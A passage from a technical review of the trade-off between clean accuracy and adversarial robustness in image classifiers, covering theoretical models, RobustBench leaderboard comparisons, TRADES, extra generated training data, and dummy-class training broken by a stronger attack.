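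A learner who doesn't know the means can multiply each training example by its label, average the results, and use the average as weights. With a single example, each weight is the correct value of 1 plus noise of standard deviation 5. On clean data the noise mostly cancels out over 10,000 features, and accuracy is above 99.99%. The attacker, however, can exploit every weight, including its noise. A correct score averages 10,000, and the attacker can lower it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 0.5 × 40,700, or about 20,000. Almost every attacked example is then misclassified. With 25 training examples, the noise in each weight shrinks to 1, the attacker can lower the score by only about 5,800, and the classifier is almost perfect on both clean and attacked data.

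In general, this method needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d, where d is the number of features, and Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other learning method can do much better. They argue that a few examples reveal only a little information about where the class means lie. The attacker can remove that information from any input, and a learner who has seen only those examples then can't tell the two classes apart.

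The amount of data needed for robustness also depends on how the data is distributed. In a second model, every feature is +1 or −1, like the nearly black-and-white pixels of MNIST. Linear classifiers again need many examples, but a classifier that first rounds each input to +1 or −1 is robust after one example, for any ε below 1. When Schmidt and colleagues added a fixed thresholding layer to real networks, it greatly reduced the data needed on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

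*Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) studies how much data robustness requires when a linear classifier can separate the classes even after the attacker's perturbations. If the gap between the classes is only just large enough for the attacker's budget, robust error after n examples can be as high as a constant times d/n, where d is the number of features, compared with a constant times 1/n for clean error. If the gap is well above the budget, robust error also falls in proportion to 1/n, regardless of d. A wide gap can therefore make robustness both possible and easy to learn, at least for linear classifiers.

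Deep networks' failures are consistent with a shortage of training data. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 93.5% accuracy under 10-step PGD on its training images but 43.5% on test images.

### How correct examples can raise clean error

A shortage of data explains low robust accuracy more readily than lost clean accuracy. Adversarial training adds correctly labelled variants of the training images, and it seems odd that this should make a classifier worse on ordinary images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can happen in linear regression without noise.

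The example has three features, with true weights θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ of 1, 0 and 1. The learner has fewer training examples than weights, so many choices of weights fit perfectly, and it picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. Similarly, many settings of a large neural network's weights fit its training set. Features 1 and 2 are uncorrelated and have average squares of 1 and 10, so an error in the second weight adds ten times as much to the average squared prediction error as an equal error in the first.

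The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with target 1. The learner gets the third weight right and sets the others to 0. The first is wrong by 1, so the clean error is 1. Adding the input (1, 1, 0), whose correct target is also 1, forces the first two weights to add up to 1, and the smallest choice is one half each. The first weight is now wrong by only 0.5, but the second, which was correct, is also wrong by 0.5. Squared error in the second weight counts ten times as much, so the clean error rises to 1 × 0.25 + 10 × 0.25 = 2.75.

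| Training data | Learned weights | Clean error |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 1 | 1.00 |
| Same, plus (1, 1, 0) | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 2.75 |
| Same, plus (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), with robust self-training | 0.91, 0.09, 1 | 0.09 |

A third example removes the ambiguity and eliminates the error. If the two features had varied equally, the second example would have lowered the error from 1 to 0.5. Raghunathan and colleagues proved more generally that extra correct examples do not increase the error when all features are uncorrelated and vary equally, or when the examples together determine every weight. In other cases they can increase it, because the preference for small weights does not depend on which features matter most in the data.

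Robust self-training, the method in the table's last row, corrects this with unlabelled data. A standard-trained model labels many new inputs, and the robust model is trained to stay close to those labels while also fitting the extra examples. The learner can tell from the unlabelled inputs that feature 2 varies a lot, so it puts most of the weight on feature 1. For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the method never increases clean error and makes robust error equal to clean error. No such proof exists for deep networks, although extra data improves both clean and robust accuracy in practice.

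### An objection to the definition of robust error

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that part of the conflict comes from the loss that adversarial training minimizes. That loss compares the network's output at the altered image x′ with the true label probabilities at the original image x. Suppose pictures like x show a cat 60% of the time, and pictures like a nearby x′ show one 80% of the time. A network that answers 60% at x and 80% at x′ is right at both points, but the loss penalizes the 80% because it compares that answer with the 60% at x. The true probabilities therefore do not minimize the loss, and minimizing it pushes a network towards constant answers where the truth varies.

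Their replacement, the self-consistent robust error or SCORE, compares both at the same point:

usual: average over x of [ max over x′ near x of D( p(y|x), q(y|x′) ) ]

SCORE: average over x of [ max over x′ near x of D( p(y|x′), q(y|x′) ) ]

Here p is the true probability of each label, q is the network's output, and D measures how much p and q differ. SCORE is zero when q equals p everywhere, so by this measure the most accurate network possible is also the most robust.

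Nobody knows p for photographs, so a model can't be trained on SCORE directly. Pang and colleagues again used the triangle inequality, this time to relate SCORE to the usual error. If D is a true distance, SCORE is at most the sum of the usual error and a constant C, and at least the difference between them. C is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. Lowering the usual error therefore helps at first, but lowering it far below C forces SCORE up. They suggest this is one reason adversarial training gets worse if it runs too long. The result also led them to replace the usual measure of difference, the KL divergence, with squared error, to which a version of the bound applies.

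On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, a wide network trained with TRADES, squared error and a million generated images reached 88.6% clean accuracy and 61.0% under AutoAttack. An earlier method with the same architecture reached 86.0% and 60.7%. Much of the gain came from reducing the weight TRADES gives to robustness. With squared error, lowering this weight from 6 to 3 raised clean accuracy from 86.6% to 88.6%, while accuracy under AutoAttack stayed near 61%. Clean accuracy is still well below the 95.2% that Raghunathan and colleagues list for standard training of the same type of network. Pang and colleagues accept that a trade-off remains when data are limited.

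They also leave the test of robustness unchanged. Robust accuracy depends only on the most likely label, which they assume stays the same within the budget, so the old and new definitions count the same errors. Their objection therefore concerns how to train a network, and the new definition cannot raise any published robust accuracy by counting failures as successes. Zhang and Sun similarly distinguish requiring a classifier to be correct at every nearby point from requiring it to give every nearby point the label that is correct at the centre. These requirements differ only where the true label changes.

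### Which assumption each side needs

The true label does change in Tsipras and colleagues' problem. Take a typical example with label +1 and a correct strong feature, and let the attacker shift every weak feature by 0.06. Under the problem's own probabilities, the odds are then about 3.5 million to one that the altered input is a −1. A classifier that answers −1 is right by SCORE's standard, which removes the conflict, but wrong by the usual standard, because the example began as a +1. Yang and colleagues avoid the conflict differently, by assuming a gap between the classes that this problem lacks.

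For photographs, the usual standard seems better, because a cat picture altered by 8/255 still shows a cat, whatever a statistical model of pixels would predict. Raghunathan and colleagues cite human vision against proofs that assume no accurate and robust classifier exists. They also reject the idea that networks are too simple to represent such a classifier, since deep networks can fit even randomly labelled images. Their own account depends on labels without noise. Morris and colleagues assume nearly the opposite of what Yang and colleagues assume. Their bound on how far the best boundary moves requires images to have some probability everywhere around that boundary, so it does not cover classes with an empty gap between them.

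If the data themselves force the conflict, the loss of clean accuracy should persist however many training images there are, whereas if a shortage of data causes it, the loss should shrink as images are added. Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the gap in clean error between adversarial and standard training shrank as they added labelled images. This favours the finite-data account, but a gap remains with all 50,000 of CIFAR-10's training images, and with more data it could close or level off.

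## Comparisons of published models: the size of the accuracy gap

The proofs on both sides do not establish how much clean accuracy robust image classifiers lose in practice. Published networks allow an estimate, because RobustBench records each network's clean accuracy and its accuracy under AutoAttack. The leaderboard does not include standard-trained counterparts for its entries, but in July 2026 Bunzel added one for almost every network on four of its tracks, 186 networks in all.

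For 90 of these networks, Bunzel found the published clean accuracy of a standard-trained model with the same architecture. A related architecture served as a proxy for another 94, and two had no match. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy against these baselines in percentage points, with the number of exact matches in brackets.

| Track | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under AutoAttack | Mean loss, all matches | Mean loss, exact matches only |
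|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 | 7.92 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 | 4.04 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 | 13.96 (10) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 | 8.52 (30) |

The average accuracy loss is smallest on the ℓ2 track, which has the weaker of the two CIFAR-10 budgets. Individual networks vary widely, with losses from 0.11 to 15.76 points on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255.

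Four of the 98 networks on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track keep less than 2% accuracy under AutoAttack, but leaving them out changes the mean clean accuracy by less than 0.2 points. Another entry, a five-layer network designed so that its robustness could be mathematically guaranteed, has 44.73% clean accuracy.

### How the reference changes the answer

Bunzel also compared the robust networks with the best and the median standard networks on Papers with Code, a site that collects published benchmark results. The table uses the site's figures for networks without extra training data. The ten most robust networks on each track are those with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack.

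| Track | Mean loss against best, all networks | Against median, all networks | Against best, ten most robust | Against median, ten most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 12.01 | 11.21 | 5.85 | 5.05 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 7.71 | 6.91 | 5.70 | 4.90 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 29.47 | 23.39 | 21.21 | 15.13 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 17.88 | 9.38 | 13.06 | 4.56 |

On ImageNet, the average robust network is 17.9 points less accurate than the best standard network (91.0%) and 9.4 points less accurate than the median one (82.5%). Much of the larger gap therefore reflects how exceptional the best network is. Comparing each robust network with the best standard network of its own year makes almost no difference, because the records are old. The best CIFAR-10 accuracy, 99.5%, dates from 2020.

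The filter for extra data also seems unreliable. On every track, the best accuracy is the same with and without the filter, and on ImageNet that accuracy is CoCa's, whose developers pretrained it on billions of additional images. Bunzel acknowledges that the site's label for extra data may be imperfect.

The architecture-matched figures come closest to measuring how much accuracy robust training loses, but they depend on which standard-trained network is the baseline. Many robust CIFAR networks are WideResNets, convolutional networks whose names give their depth and width. A WideResNet-28-10 has 28 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic design. Bunzel lists 96.0% as the standard CIFAR-10 accuracy of this architecture, but RobustBench includes a standard-trained copy with 94.78%, so the choice of baseline changes the loss by 1.2 points. For ImageNet, Bunzel used the original weights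 from a widely used model library. Using the library's newer weights, which come from an improved training recipe, would make the losses larger.

### A doubtful baseline on CIFAR-100

The largest average accuracy loss, 17.47 points on CIFAR-100, is probably too high, because at least one baseline appears to be a CIFAR-10 figure. The most robust CIFAR-100 network under AutoAttack is a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy. Bunzel puts it 20.21 points below its proxy, a WideResNet-40-8, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. That is the proxy's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The same table of baselines lists a WideResNet-28-10 at only 80.75% on CIFAR-100.

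The largest and smallest published losses are consistent with the same mistake. The largest loss on the track, 34.48 points, is the difference between 95.34% and the 60.86% of another WideResNet-70-16. The smallest is 6.90 points, but if the track's most accurate network, at 85.21%, had a baseline of 80.75%, it would show a gain instead of a loss. Nine of the 38 networks contain a WideResNet-70-16. Giving all nine a baseline of 80.75% lowers the average loss to about 14.0 points, close to the 13.96 for exact matches. CIFAR-100 still has the largest average loss of the four tracks, but 14 points is the better estimate.

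### Robust networks above their baseline

Bunzel reports that only two robust networks beat their matched baselines in clean accuracy, one by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget and one by 0.39 points on ImageNet. These are the largest gains on their tracks, but at least one other ℓ2 network also beats its baseline, with 95.51% against 95.34%.

Neither ℓ2 result is strong evidence that a network can be robust without losing clean accuracy. Both networks are compared with proxies, and the second network's proxy is the smaller WideResNet-40-8, whose 95.34% accuracy is also below the 96.0% of a WideResNet-28-10. The second network leads its proxy by 0.40 points, or 40 of the 10,000 test images, but would trail the WideResNet-28-10 by 0.26 points.

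Correcting the CIFAR-100 baseline to 80.75% clean accuracy would add two more networks to the list, with 85.21% and 83.08%. Both are mixed classifiers, which combine a robust network with a standard-trained one. But the baseline is a single network, so the comparison does not show how robust training affects the accuracy of one architecture.

### Current leaders

In April 2026, the newest entries on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 ℓ∞ leaderboards were from 2024. The table shows the most robust and most accurate networks on each leaderboard, along with newer results from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025).

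| Track | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Most robust on RobustBench (WideResNet-94-16) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Most accurate on RobustBench (mixed classifier) | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Wu and colleagues (ViT-L/2) | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Most robust on RobustBench (WideResNet-70-16) | 75.22% | 42.66% |
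| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Most accurate on RobustBench (mixed classifier) | 85.21% | 38.72% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Wu and colleagues (ViT-L/2) | 82.45% | 44.07% |

RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced, which can be below the AutoAttack figure. Its founders, Croce and colleagues, invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks so that defences don't become specialised to AutoAttack. This ranking rule lowers the scores of networks that use MeanSparse, an operator that suppresses small variations in a trained network's activations. The leading MeanSparse network on CIFAR-10 has the leaderboard's highest accuracy under AutoAttack, 75.28%, but ranks second because a stronger attack reduces its accuracy to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, MeanSparse has 44.78% accuracy under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the stronger attack. The accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network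 with a different defence falls from 71.28% to 64.20%.

Bunzel uses the AutoAttack figures and therefore names MeanSparse networks as the most robust on all four tracks. The ImageNet MeanSparse network has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack. The ℓ2 MeanSparse network has 95.51% and 87.28%, while Wu and colleagues report 97.00% and 86.06% for their ℓ2 network. The three MeanSparse networks on the CIFAR ℓ∞ leaderboards lost between 2.2 and 3.1 points under the stronger attack, so MeanSparse's 1.2-point lead in ℓ2 robustness may not be real.

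Wu and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, with TRADES and generated images. On CIFAR-10, their network's clean accuracy is 0.24 points below the standard WideResNet-28-10 baseline of 96.0% and 3.74 points below the best standard network. On CIFAR-100, their network is 1.7 points above the WideResNet-28-10 baseline and 13.6 points below the best standard network. Neither comparison shows how much clean accuracy is lost to robust training, because the right baseline is the same transformer after standard training on the same generated images.

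### Extra images

Extra training data complicates all of these comparisons. Bunzel reports that 26.5% of the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ networks used additional data, but that figure follows RobustBench's label, which evidently does not count generated images. More than 20 CIFAR-10 networks labeled as using no extra data were trained on between 1 million and 300 million synthetic images, compared with 50,000 real ones.

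That much data can raise clean accuracy by more than these losses. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer on various mixtures of real and generated images. With real images alone, it reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% under 40-step PGD. With nine generated images for every real one, it reached 94.4% and 73.8%. The 17-point rise in clean accuracy is more than twice the average architecture-matched loss on CIFAR-10. Transformers need a lot of data, so the effect may be smaller for convolutional networks.

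Training on generated images may also make networks look more robust on the leaderboard than they would be on new photographs. *Rethinking RobustBench* reports that the generated images resemble the test images much more closely than the original training images do, and that robustness improves most on the test images with the closest matches. Training on only the most similar 1% of the generated images gave robustness comparable to training on all of them.

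### Fine-tuned networks

Most practical image classifiers are made by fine-tuning, which means taking a network that someone else has trained on a large general collection and continuing its training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked accuracy and robustness throughout this process, without any adversarial training. They fine-tuned 231 copies of one vision transformer, pretrained on 14 million ImageNet images, using seven strategies and six datasets. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, linear probing adjusts only the last layer, and the other five strategies adjust or add at most about 4% of the parameters.

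Li and colleagues tested robustness on five datasets using 15-step PGD at ℓ∞ 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR budget. On Caltech256, several strategies reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 training steps. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% at around step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. The initial rise is partly automatic, because the new parameters start out random and robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. The later fall is more informative because clean accuracy kept improving. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to the network learning fragile features of the new dataset. They also found that the conflict between clean and robust accuracy was mild on CIFAR-10, whose classes overlap fully with the original training data, and sharper on datasets of bird species and dog breeds.

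The study compared fine-tuning strategies by plotting the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy that each one reached during training and measuring the area under the curve. BitFit, which adjusts only the constant added to each neuron's input, had the largest area on CIFAR-10 (0.21, against 0.11 for full fine-tuning) and on CIFAR-100. Compacter, which inserts small extra modules, had the largest area on the other three, more difficult datasets, but by only 0.01 each time.

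The sixth dataset shows the same kinds of object in several styles, including photographs, sketches and clip art. A network fine-tuned on one style showed no similar conflict when tested on the others. Its accuracy on those styles rose with its ordinary accuracy and then levelled off.

These results show that accuracy and robustness can conflict without robust training, but they don't measure how much accuracy a network loses when it is made robust. Even the most robust of these networks would have little robustness at the usual perturbation budgets.

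### Undefended networks in 2018

An older comparison suggested that greater accuracy itself makes networks more fragile. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, took 18 ImageNet networks from AlexNet (2012, 56.9% clean accuracy) to NASNet (2017, 82.7%), none with a defence. They measured the smallest change that made each network choose a randomly selected wrong class. For the networks with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness, the average ℓ∞ change followed a simple formula, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1:

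smallest change = 0.029 · ln(error rate) + 0.062

Halving the error rate lowers the change needed by about 0.02. The formula gives 0.038 (about 10/255) for AlexNet, which has an error rate of 43.1%, and 0.011 (about 3/255) for NASNet, which has an error rate of 17.3%. These distances are not comparable with RobustBench budgets because they are for forcing one particular wrong answer, which is harder than causing any mistake.

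Su and colleagues fitted the formula to six of the 18 networks, chosen because they lay on the frontier, so it describes the best cases rather than the typical one. AlexNet was the most robust network, while a small MobileNet of similar accuracy (59.1%) was among the most vulnerable. Networks in the same family had similar robustness even when they differed in size, so Su and colleagues concluded that architecture matters more than the number of parameters.

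### Why finished networks cannot show the cause

On RobustBench, by contrast, more robust networks tend to have higher clean accuracy. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks at ℓ∞ 8/255 have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, compared with 87.49% for all 98 networks. Robust ImageNet networks published in 2020 averaged 60.25% clean accuracy, and those published in 2024 averaged 77.35%. Su and colleagues compared undefended networks and found that the more accurate ones were more fragile, whereas robust networks improved on both measures as researchers used better training methods, larger architectures and more data. Neither pattern shows how a single network's clean accuracy would change if only its robustness changed.

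Models with the same architecture can still differ in other ways. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) retested RobustBench's ImageNet networks on the same 1,000 images. Two of them were Swin-B transformers with 87.8 million parameters each. One had 75.3% clean accuracy and 38.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 4/255, and the other had 79.1% and 53.1%. The second network was better on both measures, and some difference in training must explain most of its 14-point lead in robustness.

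Published networks also reflect their makers' goals. Researchers who want a high place on RobustBench choose settings that maximise robust accuracy, even if a slightly less robust network would have classified many more clean images correctly. Those who publish standard networks choose settings for clean accuracy alone. The average loss of clean accuracy in published networks may therefore be larger than robustness requires. It could also understate the loss that would appear if the standard networks were trained with the same extra data as the robust ones.

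Measuring the effect of robust training requires training the same network twice on the same images and changing only the objective. Mądry and colleagues' pair of CIFAR-10 networks, with clean accuracies of 95.2% and 87.3%, comes close to this design. The 7.9-point gap happens to equal the average drop in accuracy among Bunzel's exact matches on CIFAR-10.

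## Training experiments: how much clean accuracy can be recovered

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points in Mądry and colleagues' comparison. Researchers have tried to recover this accuracy with new loss functions, more training images, larger networks, and classifiers that combine a robust network with a standard one. Training against a weaker attacker also raises clean accuracy, but it reduces robustness. A new method is an advance only if it gives a better trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness than weakening the training attacker does, with the same architecture, training images and test attack.

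### TRADES and its weight

An image counts against a classifier's robust accuracy for one of two reasons. Either the classifier mislabels the original image, or it labels the original correctly but a decision boundary lies within the perturbation budget, so an attacker can push the image across. No image falls into both groups, so the two shares add up:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

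Robust error is the sum of natural error and boundary error. Natural error is the share of original images that the classifier gets wrong, and boundary error is the share that it gets right but misclassifies under attack. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) built a training method on this sum in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. One of their CIFAR-10 networks had 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% accuracy under 20-step PGD, so its natural error was 11.36%, its boundary error 39.50%, and its robust error 50.86%.

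Training cannot minimize these errors directly, because a count of mistakes does not change smoothly with the weights. Zhang and colleagues replaced each error with a smooth loss:

min over θ of E [ L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ within ε of x of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for image x, and L is the cross-entropy loss. The first term pulls the output on the original image towards the true label y. The second pulls the output on the altered image x′ towards the output on the original, whatever the label is. In this method, called TRADES, the weight β sets how much robustness counts. (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ.) Ordinary adversarial training has no such setting, because its only term compares f(x′) with y. The attack used during training has to start from a slightly shifted copy of the image, since the second term has zero gradient at x.

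Zhang and colleagues proved that, for two classes, a loss of this form is an upper bound on the robust error, and that no tighter bound holds for every data distribution. The version for many classes is a heuristic extension. The theorem justifies the form of the loss but does not predict how much clean accuracy a model will lose on a particular dataset.

They illustrate the conflict with points spread evenly along a line, whose labels alternate in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can move any point into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time with or without an attack. Raising β from a small value to a very large one shifts the preference from the first classifier to the second.

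The change is more gradual on photographs. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with different weights and attacked it with 20-step PGD at ε = 0.031 (nearly 8/255).

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
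| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β rises, robust accuracy improves less for each point of clean accuracy lost. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds about four points of robust accuracy per point of clean accuracy lost, while raising it from 2 to 5 adds only 0.7. On MNIST, clean accuracy falls only from 99.41% to 99.16% over the same range of β, while robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 rises from 91.09% to 95.65%.

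TRADES first appeared to improve both clean accuracy and robustness. With β = 1, a WideResNet-34-10 reached 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% under PGD, against 87.30% and 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network. In later runs with matched training settings and AutoAttack, TRADES at its usual settings mostly moved to a different point on the same trade-off, with higher robustness and lower clean accuracy. *Robust Alignment* reports a WideResNet-28-10 with 87.49% clean and 50.96% robust accuracy after ordinary adversarial training, and 85.35% and 51.88% after TRADES. On a ResNet-18, TRADES gains 0.9 points of robustness and loses 3.3 points of clean accuracy.

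Ordinary adversarial training can also trade robust accuracy for clean accuracy if the training attacker's budget is changed. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained one ResNet-18 at each of five budgets and tested all of them under 20-step PGD at 8/255. Training at 2/255 gave 91.11% clean and 28.68% robust accuracy, training at 4/255 gave 88.51% and 36.57%, and training at 8/255 gave 84.07% and 43.10%. At high clean accuracy, these models are about as robust as those trained with TRADES. At lower clean accuracy, their robust accuracy is several points below that of TRADES, perhaps because the two studies trained for different lengths of time.

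Many papers on the trade-off rank methods by the mean of clean and robust accuracy. This is a poor test because a higher mean may only reflect a better-chosen setting. In Zhang and colleagues' runs of the same method, the mean rises from 58.9% at β = 0.1 to 66.7% at β = 2.

### More images and larger networks

The second term of the TRADES loss does not use the label, so it also works on unlabelled images. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) used this to train a network on 500,000 extra photographs similar to CIFAR-10's, which a standard network had first labelled. This method, called robust self-training, gave 89.69% clean accuracy and 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues' best-known TRADES network, which is slightly larger and was trained without extra images, has 84.92% and 53.08%.

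Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) separated the effects of extra data and network size in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. Half a million extra images raised a WideResNet-70-16's clean accuracy by 5.8 points and its accuracy under AutoAttack by 8.7 points. With those images, the WideResNet-70-16 scored 1.6 points higher than a WideResNet-28-10 in clean accuracy and 3.1 points higher under AutoAttack. Their training recipe also included a smooth activation function, which partly explains why their WideResNet-28-10 is more robust than Carmon and colleagues'.

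Few real photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10, so later work generated more images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) measured how robustness grows with network size, the number of images and the quality of the generator. It found that earlier record-holders had balanced these inefficiently. A network with a better balance beat the previous record with 20% less computation for training and 70% less for classifying images.

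| Network, CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 | Extra images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| WideResNet-28-10, Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| WideResNet-70-16, Gowal and colleagues | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| WideResNet-28-10, Gowal and colleagues | 500,000 real | 89.48% | 62.76% |
| WideResNet-70-16, Gowal and colleagues | 500,000 real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
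| WideResNet-28-10, Wang, Pang and colleagues | 20 million generated | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-70-16, Wang, Pang and colleagues | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Within each architecture, more images raise both clean and robust accuracy. The WideResNet-28-10 gives the clearest estimate of how much clean accuracy extra images can recover. With standard training, it reaches about 96.0%. Ordinary adversarial training without extra images leaves it 8.5 points lower, and 20 million generated images reduce the gap to 3.6 points. This is only a rough estimate of the remaining gap, because the training recipes differ in other ways and no paper in this line of work reports a standard network trained on the same generated images.

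Gains in clean accuracy have slowed. From Wang, Pang and colleagues' largest network to Bartoldson and colleagues', robust accuracy rose by 3.0 points and clean accuracy by 0.4. Wu and colleagues' vision transformer later reached 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy, further gains of 2.1 and 1.3 points, but they also changed the architecture.

Bartoldson and colleagues' formulas predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% however large the network and dataset become. They showed people some of the attacked images that their best network misclassified, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because AutoAttack had altered some images so much that they no longer showed the labelled object. The human test was small, but if its result holds up, the usual assumption that a change of 8/255 preserves the label is sometimes false for CIFAR's tiny images,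 and a few points of the robustness gap come from images that no longer match their labels.

### Dummy classes and the attack that undid them

Other work keeps the training data the same and changes what the network has to learn. In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18s with four adversarial training methods and found that on more than 80% of test images, either all four networks resisted the attack or all four failed. They concluded that requiring the same label for an image and its attacked version is too strict.

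One method adds a dummy class for every real class, so a 10-class network has 20 outputs. In training, the label for a clean cat picture puts most of its weight on "cat" and the rest on "dummy cat", and the label for an attacked cat picture reverses those weights. At test time the classifier converts "dummy cat" back to "cat", so the network can treat clean and attacked pictures differently without making a mistake. Training took about 13% longer on average.

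Adding dummy classes to ordinary adversarial training, which changes only the labels, raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81% and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%. An early warning came when Wang and colleagues put all of the weight for attacked images on the dummy class, and the network did very well against 10-step PGD but collapsed under AutoAttack.

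*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that the softer labels had a similar weakness, which AutoAttack could not exploit. For example, a cat picture might score 5 for "cat", 3 for "dummy cat" and 1 for "dog". AutoAttack tries to push the score for "cat" below that of any other output. The easiest output to raise above it is "dummy cat", because the network was trained to raise that score on attacked cats. The attack might end with scores of 2 for "cat", 6 for "dummy cat" and 3 for "dog". This meets AutoAttack's goal, but the classifier converts "dummy cat" back to "cat", so the answer still counts as correct.

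Yu and colleagues' attack lowers the scores of the true class and its dummy class together, with more weight on whichever is currently higher, so it succeeds only when the network actually misclassifies the image. In three steps it did more damage than AutoAttack does in 4,900. With 1,000 steps it cut the network's robust accuracy from 58.61% to 29.52%, 17 points below the 46.74% that ordinary adversarial training keeps under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100 it cut robust accuracy from 25.20% to 10.55%, compared with 25.02% for the same method without dummy classes. All six dummy-class networks that Yu and colleagues retested were less robust than the methods they were meant to improve.

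Adding dummy classes does raise clean accuracy, but it lowers robustness. Hou and Liu's ordinary network, trained at half the perturbation budget, has about the same clean accuracy (88.51%) and reaches 36.57% under 20-step PGD. A stronger attack would lower the second figure by a few points, but probably not by the seven needed to bring it down to the dummy-class network's level. Training against a weaker attacker may therefore give a better trade-off.

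### Smaller gains from changed objectives

Two later methods from the same research group change the training loss but not the outputs, so they have no comparable loophole. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, started from an odd measurement. In a standard-trained network, the raw class scores change more on images that the network misclassifies under attack than on images it still classifies correctly. In an adversarially trained network, the reverse is true. They infer that adversarial training pushes the network too hard to ignore perturbations on the difficult images, which leaves the decision boundary badly placed. A simpler explanation is also possible, since an image already near the boundary needs only a small change to cross it.

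The method adds a training penalty that encourages the scores to change at a steady rate between the original and the attacked image. In practice, it takes the image halfway between the two and penalizes the network if the scores change more on one side of this midpoint than on the other.

*Robust Alignment* studies fragile images, which the network classifies correctly but which an attack with a tenth of the budget can cause it to misclassify. Weakening the training attack on these images improved clean accuracy and barely affected robustness, while weakening it on all the other images badly damaged robustness. The method therefore uses a weaker attack on the fragile images. It also makes two randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image, attacks both, and trains the network so that its output on a blend of the attacked copies matches the blend of its outputs on the unattacked copies.

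All three papers give the same figures for their ResNet-18 baseline, so their results on CIFAR-10 without extra data are directly comparable.

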